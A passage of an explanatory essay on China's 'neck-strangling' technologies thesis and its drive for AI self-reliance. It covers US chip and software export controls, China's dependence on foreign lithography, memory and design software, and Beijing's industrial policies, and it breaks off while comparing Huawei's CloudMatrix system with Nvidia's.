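# China's "neck-strangling" technologies thesis and the drive for AI self-reliance

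## The phrase, the 2018 list and the official argument

A "neck-strangling" technology (卡脖子技术) is one that China must import and that a foreign government could cut off. Chinese officials and commentators argue that this dependence threatens national security, so China must learn to make the technology itself. They call this goal self-reliance, the ability to develop and make key technologies without foreign consent. American sanctions against the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and its larger rival Huawei in 2019 gave the argument its force. Artificial intelligence became central to the argument in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

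In all these cases the United States used export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require the seller to get a licence first. An export control can cover a whole class of product or a single named customer.

### What the words mean

The phrase 卡脖子 combines 卡 (qiǎ), to clamp or jam, with 脖子 (bózi), the neck, and means to have someone by the throat. English translators have not settled on one version. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has used both "stranglehold" and "chokepoint". The state newspaper China Daily used "bottleneck" in the headline of *Breaking the bottleneck priority for scientific research and innovation* (2020), but the article itself described American attempts to "hold China by the throat".

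"Bottleneck" is the mildest of these translations, and it loses the implication that someone is causing the harm on purpose. English readers may also not realize that the Chinese phrase was used at all. In the English text of *Xi Jinping's Sept. 2020 Speech on Science and Technology Development*, Xi traces many "bottleneck" problems to weak basic research. The Chinese sentence, as quoted by the news site Kankanews, uses 卡脖子.

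Two older official phrases have related meanings. "Key and core technologies" (关键核心技术) is the broader one. The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *Key Core Technologies* defines them as existing or emerging technologies that promise critical strategic advantages to the countries that control them. This definition includes many technologies that nobody could withhold from China. In *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2024) count electric cars and solar panels among them, where China leads or nearly does, as well as AI and quantum computing, where it hopes to lead. The other phrase, "controlled by others" (受制于人), describes dependence, while 卡脖子 also implies that someone is using that dependence to apply pressure.

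The official reasoning also shifted, from worry that foreigners would sell products but keep the know-how to worry that they would stop selling the products. A State Council plan of 2006 already said that real core technologies "cannot be bought", but as the Center for Strategic Translation reads it, Chinese firms would learn to make them by joining the world economy. After 2018, as Naughton and colleagues describe it, official attention turned to areas where an interruption of foreign supply would cause serious disruption.

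In *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still apply the phrase to high-end chips, core software and key equipment.

### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US Department of Commerce issued a denial order barring American companies from supplying ZTE, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. CSET's appendix *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies* summarises a Chinese newspaper article from that week, which attributed the damage to ZTE being "completely reliant" on foreign suppliers for the high-speed optical and electronic chips in its network equipment. Within a month ZTE had halted its main operations. Washington lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to a $1 billion fine and new management.

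Huawei was a larger target. Canadian police arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at American request. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, China's leaders quickly saw that Huawei might soon struggle to obtain American technology. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling American technology to a named company. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (Segal 2021) reports that Huawei became the world's largest smartphone seller in June 2020 but had fallen to ninth place by October 2021.

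The drive for self-reliance predates the sanctions, as the 2006 plan and several of Xi's earlier speeches show. The ZTE and Huawei cases showed that an order from a government department in Washington could stop a leading Chinese company.

### The list of thirty-five

Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, began a series on the subject on 19 April 2018, days after the ZTE order. It ran 35 articles between April and July, each on one technology that China had to import. CSET points out in a brief that the series was unusual. Official texts are full of complaints that others control China's key technologies, but they rarely name the technologies or who controls them. The newspaper named both and speculated about the effects of a cut-off.

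The three entries that matter most for AI are chips, lithography and electronic design automation (EDA). Lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the precision of the machine limits how fine the circuits can be. EDA is the software engineers use to design chips. The table gives these and four other entries on computing and automation, with figures from a summary China's Ministry of Education published in 2020, which CSET translated as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). For figures in nanometres (billionths of a metre), smaller is better.

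| Entry | Gap or dependence, as of 2018 | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Best Chinese machine 90 nanometres; a dozen or so abroad | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| Chips | Mass production at 28 nanometres in China, 10 abroad | Intel (US), Arm (UK) |
| Operating systems | Android 85.9% of the market in 2017, Apple's iOS 14% | Google, Apple, Microsoft (US) |
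| EDA software | Three foreign firms take 70% of world revenue | Cadence, Synopsys (US), Mentor (now Siemens, Germany) |
| Photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) | Almost all of those for liquid crystal displays imported | TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and others (Japan) |
| Database systems | A handful of American firms hold most of the market | Oracle, IBM, Microsoft, Teradata (US) |
| "Core algorithms" | Chinese industrial robots less stable, with more failures | FANUC, Yaskawa (Japan), ABB (Switzerland), KUKA (Germany) |

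The lithography figure, 90 nanometres, was the best a Chinese-built machine could do, and it came from a machine shown at an exhibition of work done between 2011 and 2015. Factories in China were mass-producing chips at 28 nanometres at best, but they could buy their machines abroad. Without foreign machines, their capability would fall towards 90 nanometres, so the chip entry alone understates China's dependence on them.

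The list includes no AI chips and no AI frameworks, the software libraries developers use to write AI models. Its entry on "core algorithms" is about the controllers and servo motors of factory robots, not AI, and why a Chinese robot with six or more motors moves less reliably than a Japanese one. Naughton and colleagues note that official thinking puts AI among the disruptive technologies in which China means to lead, which may explain these omissions. Still, the entries on lithography, chips and EDA cover underlying technologies for which Chinese AI depended on foreign suppliers in 2018.

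The rest of the list is varied. It includes steel for landing gear, milling cutters for railway maintenance, the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines, and laser sensors for self-driving cars. A few entries barely fit the idea of a supply that someone could cut off. Airworthiness standards involve certification by American and European regulators. The laboratory method iCLIP, which maps where proteins bind to RNA, is unpatented, and researchers can learn it from journals, but it requires skill and imported reagents. The newspaper had therefore listed some things that China did badly alongside those that other countries could withhold.

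### From Xi's speeches to a list of research tasks

Xi had laid out most of the reasoning two years before the ZTE case. In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), he called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that depends on others for its core components, however large, to a house built on someone else's foundation. He said China could not buy core technology and would have to do its own research.

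Xi qualified his argument in the same speech, though later accounts of Chinese policy often omit this. He described two camps, one that wanted China to free itself of foreign technology entirely and one that wanted it to build on what foreigners had done, and called both "a little too absolute". He asked officials to sort technologies into those China could import if they were "secure and controllable", those it could import and improve on, those it could develop with partners, and those it had to master alone.

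The tone was harder by April 2018. On 20 April, the day the newspaper's article on ZTE's chips came out, Xi addressed a second conference on the same subject. Chinese state media released only a summary of his speech, by the Xinhua reporters Zhang and Zhu (2018). The summary, in *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech*, describes core technologies as "important instruments of the state". Xi then toured chip and fibre-optic businesses in Wuhan. There he called for self-reliance and praised what China had built during its Cold War isolation, according to *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*, an analysis by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

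The most detailed account is a speech Xi gave on 28 May 2018, which the party journal Qiushi did not publish until March 2021. *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* lists "prominent bottlenecks" in high-end microchips, basic software and hardware, development platforms and basic algorithms, among other things. This list comes closer to describing what AI depends on than anything in the newspaper series. Xi also argues that China may be unable to buy core technologies when it needs them, and that it can guarantee its economic and military security only by holding them in its own hands. In September 2018 he told factory workers that protectionism abroad was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance", as quoted by Segal.

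In his September 2020 speech to scientists, Xi repeated that others control some of China's critical technologies. He said the root of many neck-strangling problems was that basic theory could not keep up. He also said a country under blockade had even more reason not to isolate itself, and asked for more scientific cooperation with foreigners.

Five days later Bai Chunli, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, said that the academy would turn the list of items with which the United States was strangling China into a list of research tasks. Finet's commentary *這幾天中國發生了三件大事,你知道嗎?(三)* gives the Chinese wording. Bai's examples, in Global Times' *China's science academy drafts a plan on key technology innovations* (2020), were aviation tyres, bearing steel and lithography machines. Caixin's *China's Top Science Academy Vows to Counter Tech Decoupling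 With U.S* (2020) gave a ten-year horizon for the work. The South China Morning Post reported that the academy had already begun five projects in 2019, on subjects including chips and software.

Bai's list was probably different from the newspaper's. His included aviation tyres, which are not among the newspaper's 35 items, and Naughton and colleagues describe an internal academy list that shares only a few items with the published one. Outsiders therefore cannot check the state's actual priorities against the only detailed list they have.

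### The argument, step by step

None of these speeches and articles sets the argument out in order. What follows is a reconstruction from them, for any given technology:

1. A few foreign firms supply it, and China cannot get it elsewhere.
2. A foreign government is able and willing to stop those firms from selling.
3. China could not make or find a substitute before its stocks and workarounds ran out.
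4. Going without would do grave damage to the economy or to national defence.
5. So China must build the technology at home, before anyone cuts it off.

The supply of lithography tools is concentrated in a few firms, but the leading makers are Dutch and Japanese. CSET (2021), in a paper on the chip supply chain, lists these tools among the things American firms do not make. The United States therefore cannot cut off the supply alone. It needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, or some control over parts that go into the machines. The argument thus requires the governments behind those firms to act together, as well as a concentrated supply.

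Willingness is harder to establish, and it differs from one technology to the next. ZTE and Huawei show that the United States will cut off a company's chips, but they are weak evidence that anyone would embargo milling cutters. The ZTE order also lasted only three months, so the premise is incomplete without a duration. Chinese readers could find evidence of intent in American writing. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment as a way to "sustain China's chip dependence", though a think tank does not make policy. But foreign governments also have to consider retaliation, and Xi, as Segal quotes him, regards other countries' dependence on Chinese supply chains as a deterrent. One Chinese study that tries to measure the problem, *"卡脖子"技术甄别模型构建及应用*, uses patent data to score technologies on their value, the size of the gap, the strength of the monopoly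 and the difficulty of a breakthrough. None of the four measures whether a foreign government would cut the supply.

A substitute would come in time only if China could hold out for as long as it needed to catch up. The experts in the newspaper series disagreed about how long catching up would take. An executive at China's leading lithography company recalled an ASML engineer telling him that even the blueprints would not be enough to copy the machine. Hu Weiwu, who worked on the Chinese Loongson processors, thought that China could have coped with the ZTE embargo if it had come in 2023. Xia Gang, an engineer quoted in the article on EDA, expected a long software embargo to make China "stand on its own feet", but called a short one "very worrying" because Chinese chip designers would look for pirated copies and wait for it to end.

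ZTE nearly closed and Huawei lost most of its phone business. That is grave damage to a company, but the thesis is about damage to a country. Losing access to chips could plausibly cause such damage because so many industries use them. The case is weaker for heavy-duty gas turbines, which the newspaper called "irreplaceable" for energy security while putting them at 3% of China's generating capacity.

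Even if all of this is true, the case for building at home holds only if China can do it at a bearable cost, and if stockpiling, finding other suppliers or threatening retaliation would protect it less well. The computer scientist Li Guojie warned in the article on chips that money alone would not close the gap. When Xi sorted technologies in 2016, he applied this conclusion in full only to "the most crucial and the most core", and Segal thinks Chinese leaders know that complete self-reliance is unrealistic. Policy has nevertheless spread much wider. Naughton and colleagues found that by 2023 the concern with a few dangerous dependencies had become a general call to replace imported technology.

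## Where Chinese AI depends on foreign suppliers

Developers usually write a large AI model in PyTorch, an AI framework that began at an American company. PyTorch runs the model's arithmetic on AI chips, most often Nvidia's, which need very fast memory that comes mainly from South Korea. Engineers design the chips with American software, and a Taiwanese factory makes them with Dutch machines. Foreign governments ban the sale of some of these products to China and allow the sale of others under licence, but they have no practical way to withhold PyTorch.

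### The controls of October 2022 and what followed

Before October 2022, American controls on technology sales to China mostly concerned military users and named companies such as Huawei. Any other Chinese firm could buy Nvidia's best chips. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, began restricting sales of advanced computing products based on how powerful they were and whether they were going to China, whoever the buyer was.

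The October 2022 controls included restrictions on advanced computing chips and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS also restricted certain activities of "U.S. persons", so American engineers needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's law firm notice *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the licensing requirements as "China-wide". ZTE and Huawei had been accused of breaking American law, but after October 2022 a Chinese company could lose access to a chip without being accused of any wrongdoing.

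Nvidia responded with weaker chips designed to fall just under the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. A month later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that factories making chips for other companies should carry out. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

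Washington has also loosened controls. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the change from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025) and has since renewed the suspension. In January 2026 BIS began considering case by case whether to allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Hopper-generation Nvidia chip.

BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The January rule, in the Federal Register (2026), sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, but the newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and does not. The rule kept a presumption of refusal for chips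 shipped from outside the United States. H200s come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on the way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them there.

### Renting chips abroad

All of these rules left a large gap, because a Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could rent time on the same chip in another country. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Guidance issued in May 2026 did not change this. It confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), but a company that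 rents chips never receives them.

BIS filed a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The rule attaches a condition to the export of the chip rather than redefining renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there.

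By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Developers train the largest models on hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold leaves Chinese customers room to run models and do small experiments, but not to train a frontier model. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's computing over several sites. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and its effect will depend heavily on what sellers can claim not to have known.

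The day after the filing, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, so about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

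### AI chips and their memory

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. China's alternatives come from Huawei, Cambricon and several smaller designers. On paper, the best of them have narrowed the gap with Western chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Nvidia's B200 has three times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, whereas leading Western chips in 2018 were about ten times as fast as leading Chinese ones. The 910C moves data to and from its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200.

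The larger problem was the number of chips China could make. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China. SMIC was the only Chinese manufacturer that could make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC had introduced in 2018. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Huawei's figures also overstate Chinese manufacturing capacity, because some of its chips relied on dies made by TSMC. By one estimate they cite, TSMC made more than two million of these silicon dies after shell companies ordered them in breach of the export controls.

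High-bandwidth memory is a second limit on output. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Large models constantly move data in and out of memory, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report from a German research institute, found that China could not yet get this memory from its own producers and that Huawei had reportedly stockpiled Korean supplies before the controls began. Huawei can keep building AI chips from that stockpile only until it runs out. Later in 2025, the company said its next AI chips would use memory of its own design.

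For late 2026 the best measure of the gap between China and America is total compute, since a country can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates the ratio of America's installed compute to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington is permissive, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. If it strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio that year is 12 to 1. If the American total is about the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have roughly 40% less compute under strict enforcement. These are scenario estimates, and small changes in assumptions could change them substantially, but they suggest that Chinese firms still get a large share of their compute from chips that Washington could deny them.

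The shortage affects training more than inference (running a finished model). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute as saying that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks. Tao writes for the state-owned Global Times, which has a strong incentive to present domestic chips favourably. Even so, Xiang Ligang, another expert Tao quotes, expects the best Chinese models to trail the best American ones for "quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive.

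### Lithography

SMIC's difficulties come partly from the machines it cannot buy. The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern it can print, and engineers estimate the limit with a formula:

smallest half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

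The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These are called immersion machines, and their limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With the NA of 0.33 that most of them have, the limit is about 10. (Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for a generation of chips and do not describe the width of anything on them.)

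A factory without EUV can still go below 36 nanometres by printing one layer in several passes, each filling in lines between those already there. Every pass adds time and another chance of misalignment, so costs rise and more chips fail. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips this way, on DUV machines that China had stockpiled from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so SMIC's low yields must partly reflect its experience and the rest of its equipment.

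SMIC has since made Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip produced in China when it came out in late 2025. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Kirin performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China. The Dutch government withheld the licence in 2019, under American pressure. In 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, and Japan restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment. The United States therefore has the allied cooperation it needs for a lithography embargo, at least for now.

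China's own lithography machines have improved since the 2018 newspaper series, when the best could manage 90 nanometres. Lee reports that by September 2026 China was said to have begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. If this is right, it is the most important change at any stage of the chain, since it would let China keep expanding its factories without ASML. But there are no published yields from a factory that uses the machines. The analyst Samirul Ariff Othman told Lee that the question now was whether China could make them reliably and get competitive yields.

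Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. CSIS examined a machine from Hangzhou that officials said was precise to 0.6 nanometres. It draws patterns point by point with an electron beam, which is useful for research but far too slow for mass production. CSIS also argues that local governments and companies gain funding and recognition by exaggerating such results.

Much less is known about Chinese EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed many years to get from a prototype to a machine that a factory could run all day.

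### Chip design software

An advanced chip has billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand. EDA software arranges and connects them, then checks the design against the rules of the factory that will make the chip. Of the three dominant suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys are American, and Siemens EDA does much of its work in the United States. In August 2022, BIS restricted EDA software for a new transistor structure used in the most advanced chips, but Chinese designers could still buy nearly all other EDA software.

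In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the three suppliers telling them that they now needed a licence to sell EDA software to China. It could do this without publishing a rule or giving notice. Synopsys halted its Chinese sales and withdrew its financial forecasts. At the time, Washington was accusing Beijing of holding back exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need and whose supply China dominates. The two governments agreed on a truce in London in June. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, and the suppliers began to restore access.

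The episode is good evidence that the United States is willing to cut off EDA software and can do so within days. It is also evidence that China can sometimes get restrictions lifted by using a chokehold of its own. It reveals little about whether China could manage without the software, because five weeks was too short for most of the effects to matter. Designers keep their installed copies when an embargo begins, but they lose updates, technical support and, eventually, the keys that keep time-limited licences running. Xia Gang had warned about this kind of short embargo in the 2018 series.

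Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed electronic design automation (EDA) tools for chips of the 14-nanometre generation and older. But in 2025 MERICS found that China's AI chip designers still depended on Western EDA software and on processor designs from the British company Arm.

### Frameworks and CUDA

AI software contains two quite different kinds of dependence, and discussions of self-reliance often run them together.

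PyTorch and its older rival TensorFlow are open source, so anyone may copy, change and keep using the code. American export controls generally do not apply to openly published software. The US government could make it harder for Chinese engineers to contribute to these projects or to use GitHub, the American site that hosts much of the world's open code, but it could not take back the copies they already have.

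Chinese developers still depend on these frameworks, in that they mostly choose them over domestic ones. MERICS searched Gitee, China's main code-hosting site, and got 684 results for Huawei's framework MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Search counts are a crude measure, but Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, which should, if anything, have favoured MindSpore. Baidu's PaddlePaddle has done better, especially in industry. Huawei has also joined the foundation that runs PyTorch and writes extensions so that PyTorch works on its own chips, which suggests it doesn't expect to lose access.

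CUDA is Nvidia's software, and it runs only on Nvidia's chips. When a developer uses PyTorch to multiply two large tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a CUDA routine that Nvidia has spent years tuning for its hardware. On another company's chip, PyTorch needs an equivalent routine from that company. If that routine is missing, runs slowly or crashes, the developer has to fix the problem or go back to Nvidia. Developers have also written a great deal of code directly for CUDA, which must be rewritten to run on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The chip designer Moore Threads offers a software layer that lets its chips accept CUDA code, but the company has to keep up with every change Nvidia makes.

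This lock-in helps explain why Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia chips even when domestic ones were available. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Switching is easier for inference, where engineers need to adapt only the finished model. According to Tao, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's chips listed support in November 2026 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the main Chinese models.

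### Which layers fit the official argument

EUV lithography fits the "neck-strangling" thesis best. Only one company supplies the machines, governments have for years refused to let it sell them to China, and China has no substitute. The thesis also assumes that going without the technology does grave damage, which depends on how much China's economy and armed forces come to need the most advanced AI. High-bandwidth memory fits nearly as well, unless Huawei's own version can replace Korean supplies in quantity. Immersion DUV lithography met the same conditions until recently, but may no longer meet them if the new Chinese machines work.

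AI chips fit the "neck-strangling" description for training large models, but only partly for inference, where China has usable substitutes. Beijing has also left 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought a shortage would cause grave damage. Beijing may, however, have decided to accept a shortage now so that it can build a domestic industry before a worse one.

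The third premise, that China could not find a substitute in time, is the unproven one for electronic design automation (EDA) software. The 2025 cut-off ended too soon to test it.

Open-source frameworks do not satisfy the second premise, since no government can stop the supply. CUDA does not really fit the argument either. Nvidia gives it away, and a company without Nvidia chips has no use for it, so an embargo on CUDA alone would add little to an embargo on the chips. CUDA makes replacing those chips slower and more expensive.

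## The self-reliance policies and their results

After the October 2022 controls, China's leaders became more specific about what they wanted China to make for itself. On 21 February 2023 Xi chaired a study session on basic research for the Politburo, 24 officials near the top of the Communist Party. Much of his speech repeated what he had told scientists in 2020, including the appeal for more cooperation with foreigners. But he also called for a "tough battle" to replace foreign scientific equipment, operating systems and basic software with Chinese ones, according to the translation in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes the Effective Strengthening of Basic Research*.

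In April 2025 Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he told officials to "face disparities head-on", to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software. In his 2016 speech he had allowed for imports, but by 2025 he wanted China to control all the hardware and software that AI runs on.

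In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, highlights the plan's call for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology and for "decisive breakthroughs" in fields including semiconductors and software. For chips, the plan covers advanced manufacturing, high-performance processors, high-density memory, and the equipment and materials to make them. For software, it covers operating systems, databases, compilers and industrial design tools.

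The plan sets a goal of 85% self-sufficiency in seeds, but its table of twenty main indicators includes no figure for chips. According to *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Kreab, the emphasis is shifting from chip self-sufficiency as the main measure of success towards getting AI into use. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls a different mood five years earlier, when Chinese science officials mostly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States.

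### Directing research and paying for it

Xi calls his method for hard technical problems the "new whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制). The state chooses a goal and assigns laboratories, universities and companies to work on it together. China built its first nuclear weapons and satellites in a similar way, but companies now have a larger role. Xi said in 2023 that leading technology firms should help set the research questions, answer them and judge the answers.

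In chipmaking, that firm is Huawei. *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) describes a network of about 2,000 companies around it, along with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency back Huawei's role. This arrangement helps Chinese toolmakers get the experience they need, which is hard when factories can buy proven foreign machines and have little reason to try unproven Chinese ones. American controls removed much of that choice. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support.

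The weakness of the self-reliance effort is that Huawei competes with many of the other companies that depend on it. American Affairs reports that SMIC has faced pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs despite low yields. Capacity that SMIC gives Huawei is unavailable to other AI chip designers, such as Biren and Moore Threads. Officials at the industry ministry think Huawei has too much influence.

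That ministry oversees the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which invests state money in chip companies. Its third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). It has put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). CXMT matters for AI because it is the Chinese company closest to mass-producing high-bandwidth memory.

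The fund can keep a factory going through years of losses, which private investors might not do. But corruption scandals in its earlier phases have made officials cautious, and American Affairs says the third phase has paid out slowly. In late 2025 the government launched a separate venture capital fund that could reach a trillion yuan and can wait fifteen to twenty years for a return. That timeline suits lithography better than a normal venture fund's, but managers with that much time may also be slow to notice that a project has failed.

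### Buying Chinese

In his April 2025 speech, Xi listed government procurement among the tools for developing AI. State buyers can give a domestic supplier its first large orders and the complaints and bug reports it needs to improve its products.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a confidential directive, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. Since January 2026, government buyers have also had to treat a bid for a domestic product as if it were 20% lower. A Chinese server offered at 100 yuan counts as 80, so it beats an imported one offered at 90.

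These rules work best where managers can count what they have bought. *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (Ding, 2023) reported that the Chinese server maker Inspur supplied 56% of the state-owned companies under central government control, but only 31% of China's 500 largest companies. Software was harder to replace because employees want to keep the tools they know. Chinese products had less than a quarter of the market for more advanced business-management and computer-aided design software. In a 2021 survey of 1,578 computer vision researchers and students that Ding cites, over 70% of those with jobs in the field used PyTorch, and only 6.5% had used a Chinese framework.

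Beijing has also pressed private companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips. In 2025 officials demanded that companies justify their orders for the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker chips for the Chinese market, according to SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, a summary of a Financial Times report. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic chips by the time Washington allowed sales of the much faster H200. Companies now need Chinese approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington permits, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

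The self-reliance policies have helped domestic chip designers. Cambricon made a profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, after losing 533 million a year earlier (Yeo and Li, 2025, *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*). The policies have hurt Chinese AI developers, because they get less compute than the United States would let them buy.

### Making other countries depend on China

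As well as pursuing self-reliance, China aims to keep other countries dependent on it as a deterrent. In the Five-Year Plan, which also covers chips and software, its leaders promise to keep strengthening the country's advantages in rare earths.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car factories abroad use these magnets in motors and sensors, and some had to pause production within weeks. In response, Washington withdrew its letters on chip design software and allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again after a ban of about three months. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues cite Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, as saying that resuming H20 sales was necessary to get rare-earth shipments moving.

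In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The United States had used the same kind of rule against Huawei in 2020. Under a later truce, China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries.

China's rare-earth leverage has worked, but it has not got China everything it wanted. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for lithography machines. More than a year later, Chinese AI chipmakers still could not buy the latest memory from South Korean or American firms, as The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

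The threat may also weaken as China uses it. A carmaker that has run out of magnets has reason to look for another supplier, just as China did after the United States banned sales of American parts to ZTE in 2018. Mines and refineries outside China are also much easier to build than EUV machines.

### Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main test of whether these policies can replace Nvidia. The company's approach is to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, which Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, each about three times as fast:

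384 ÷ 72 ≈ 5.3 times as many chips

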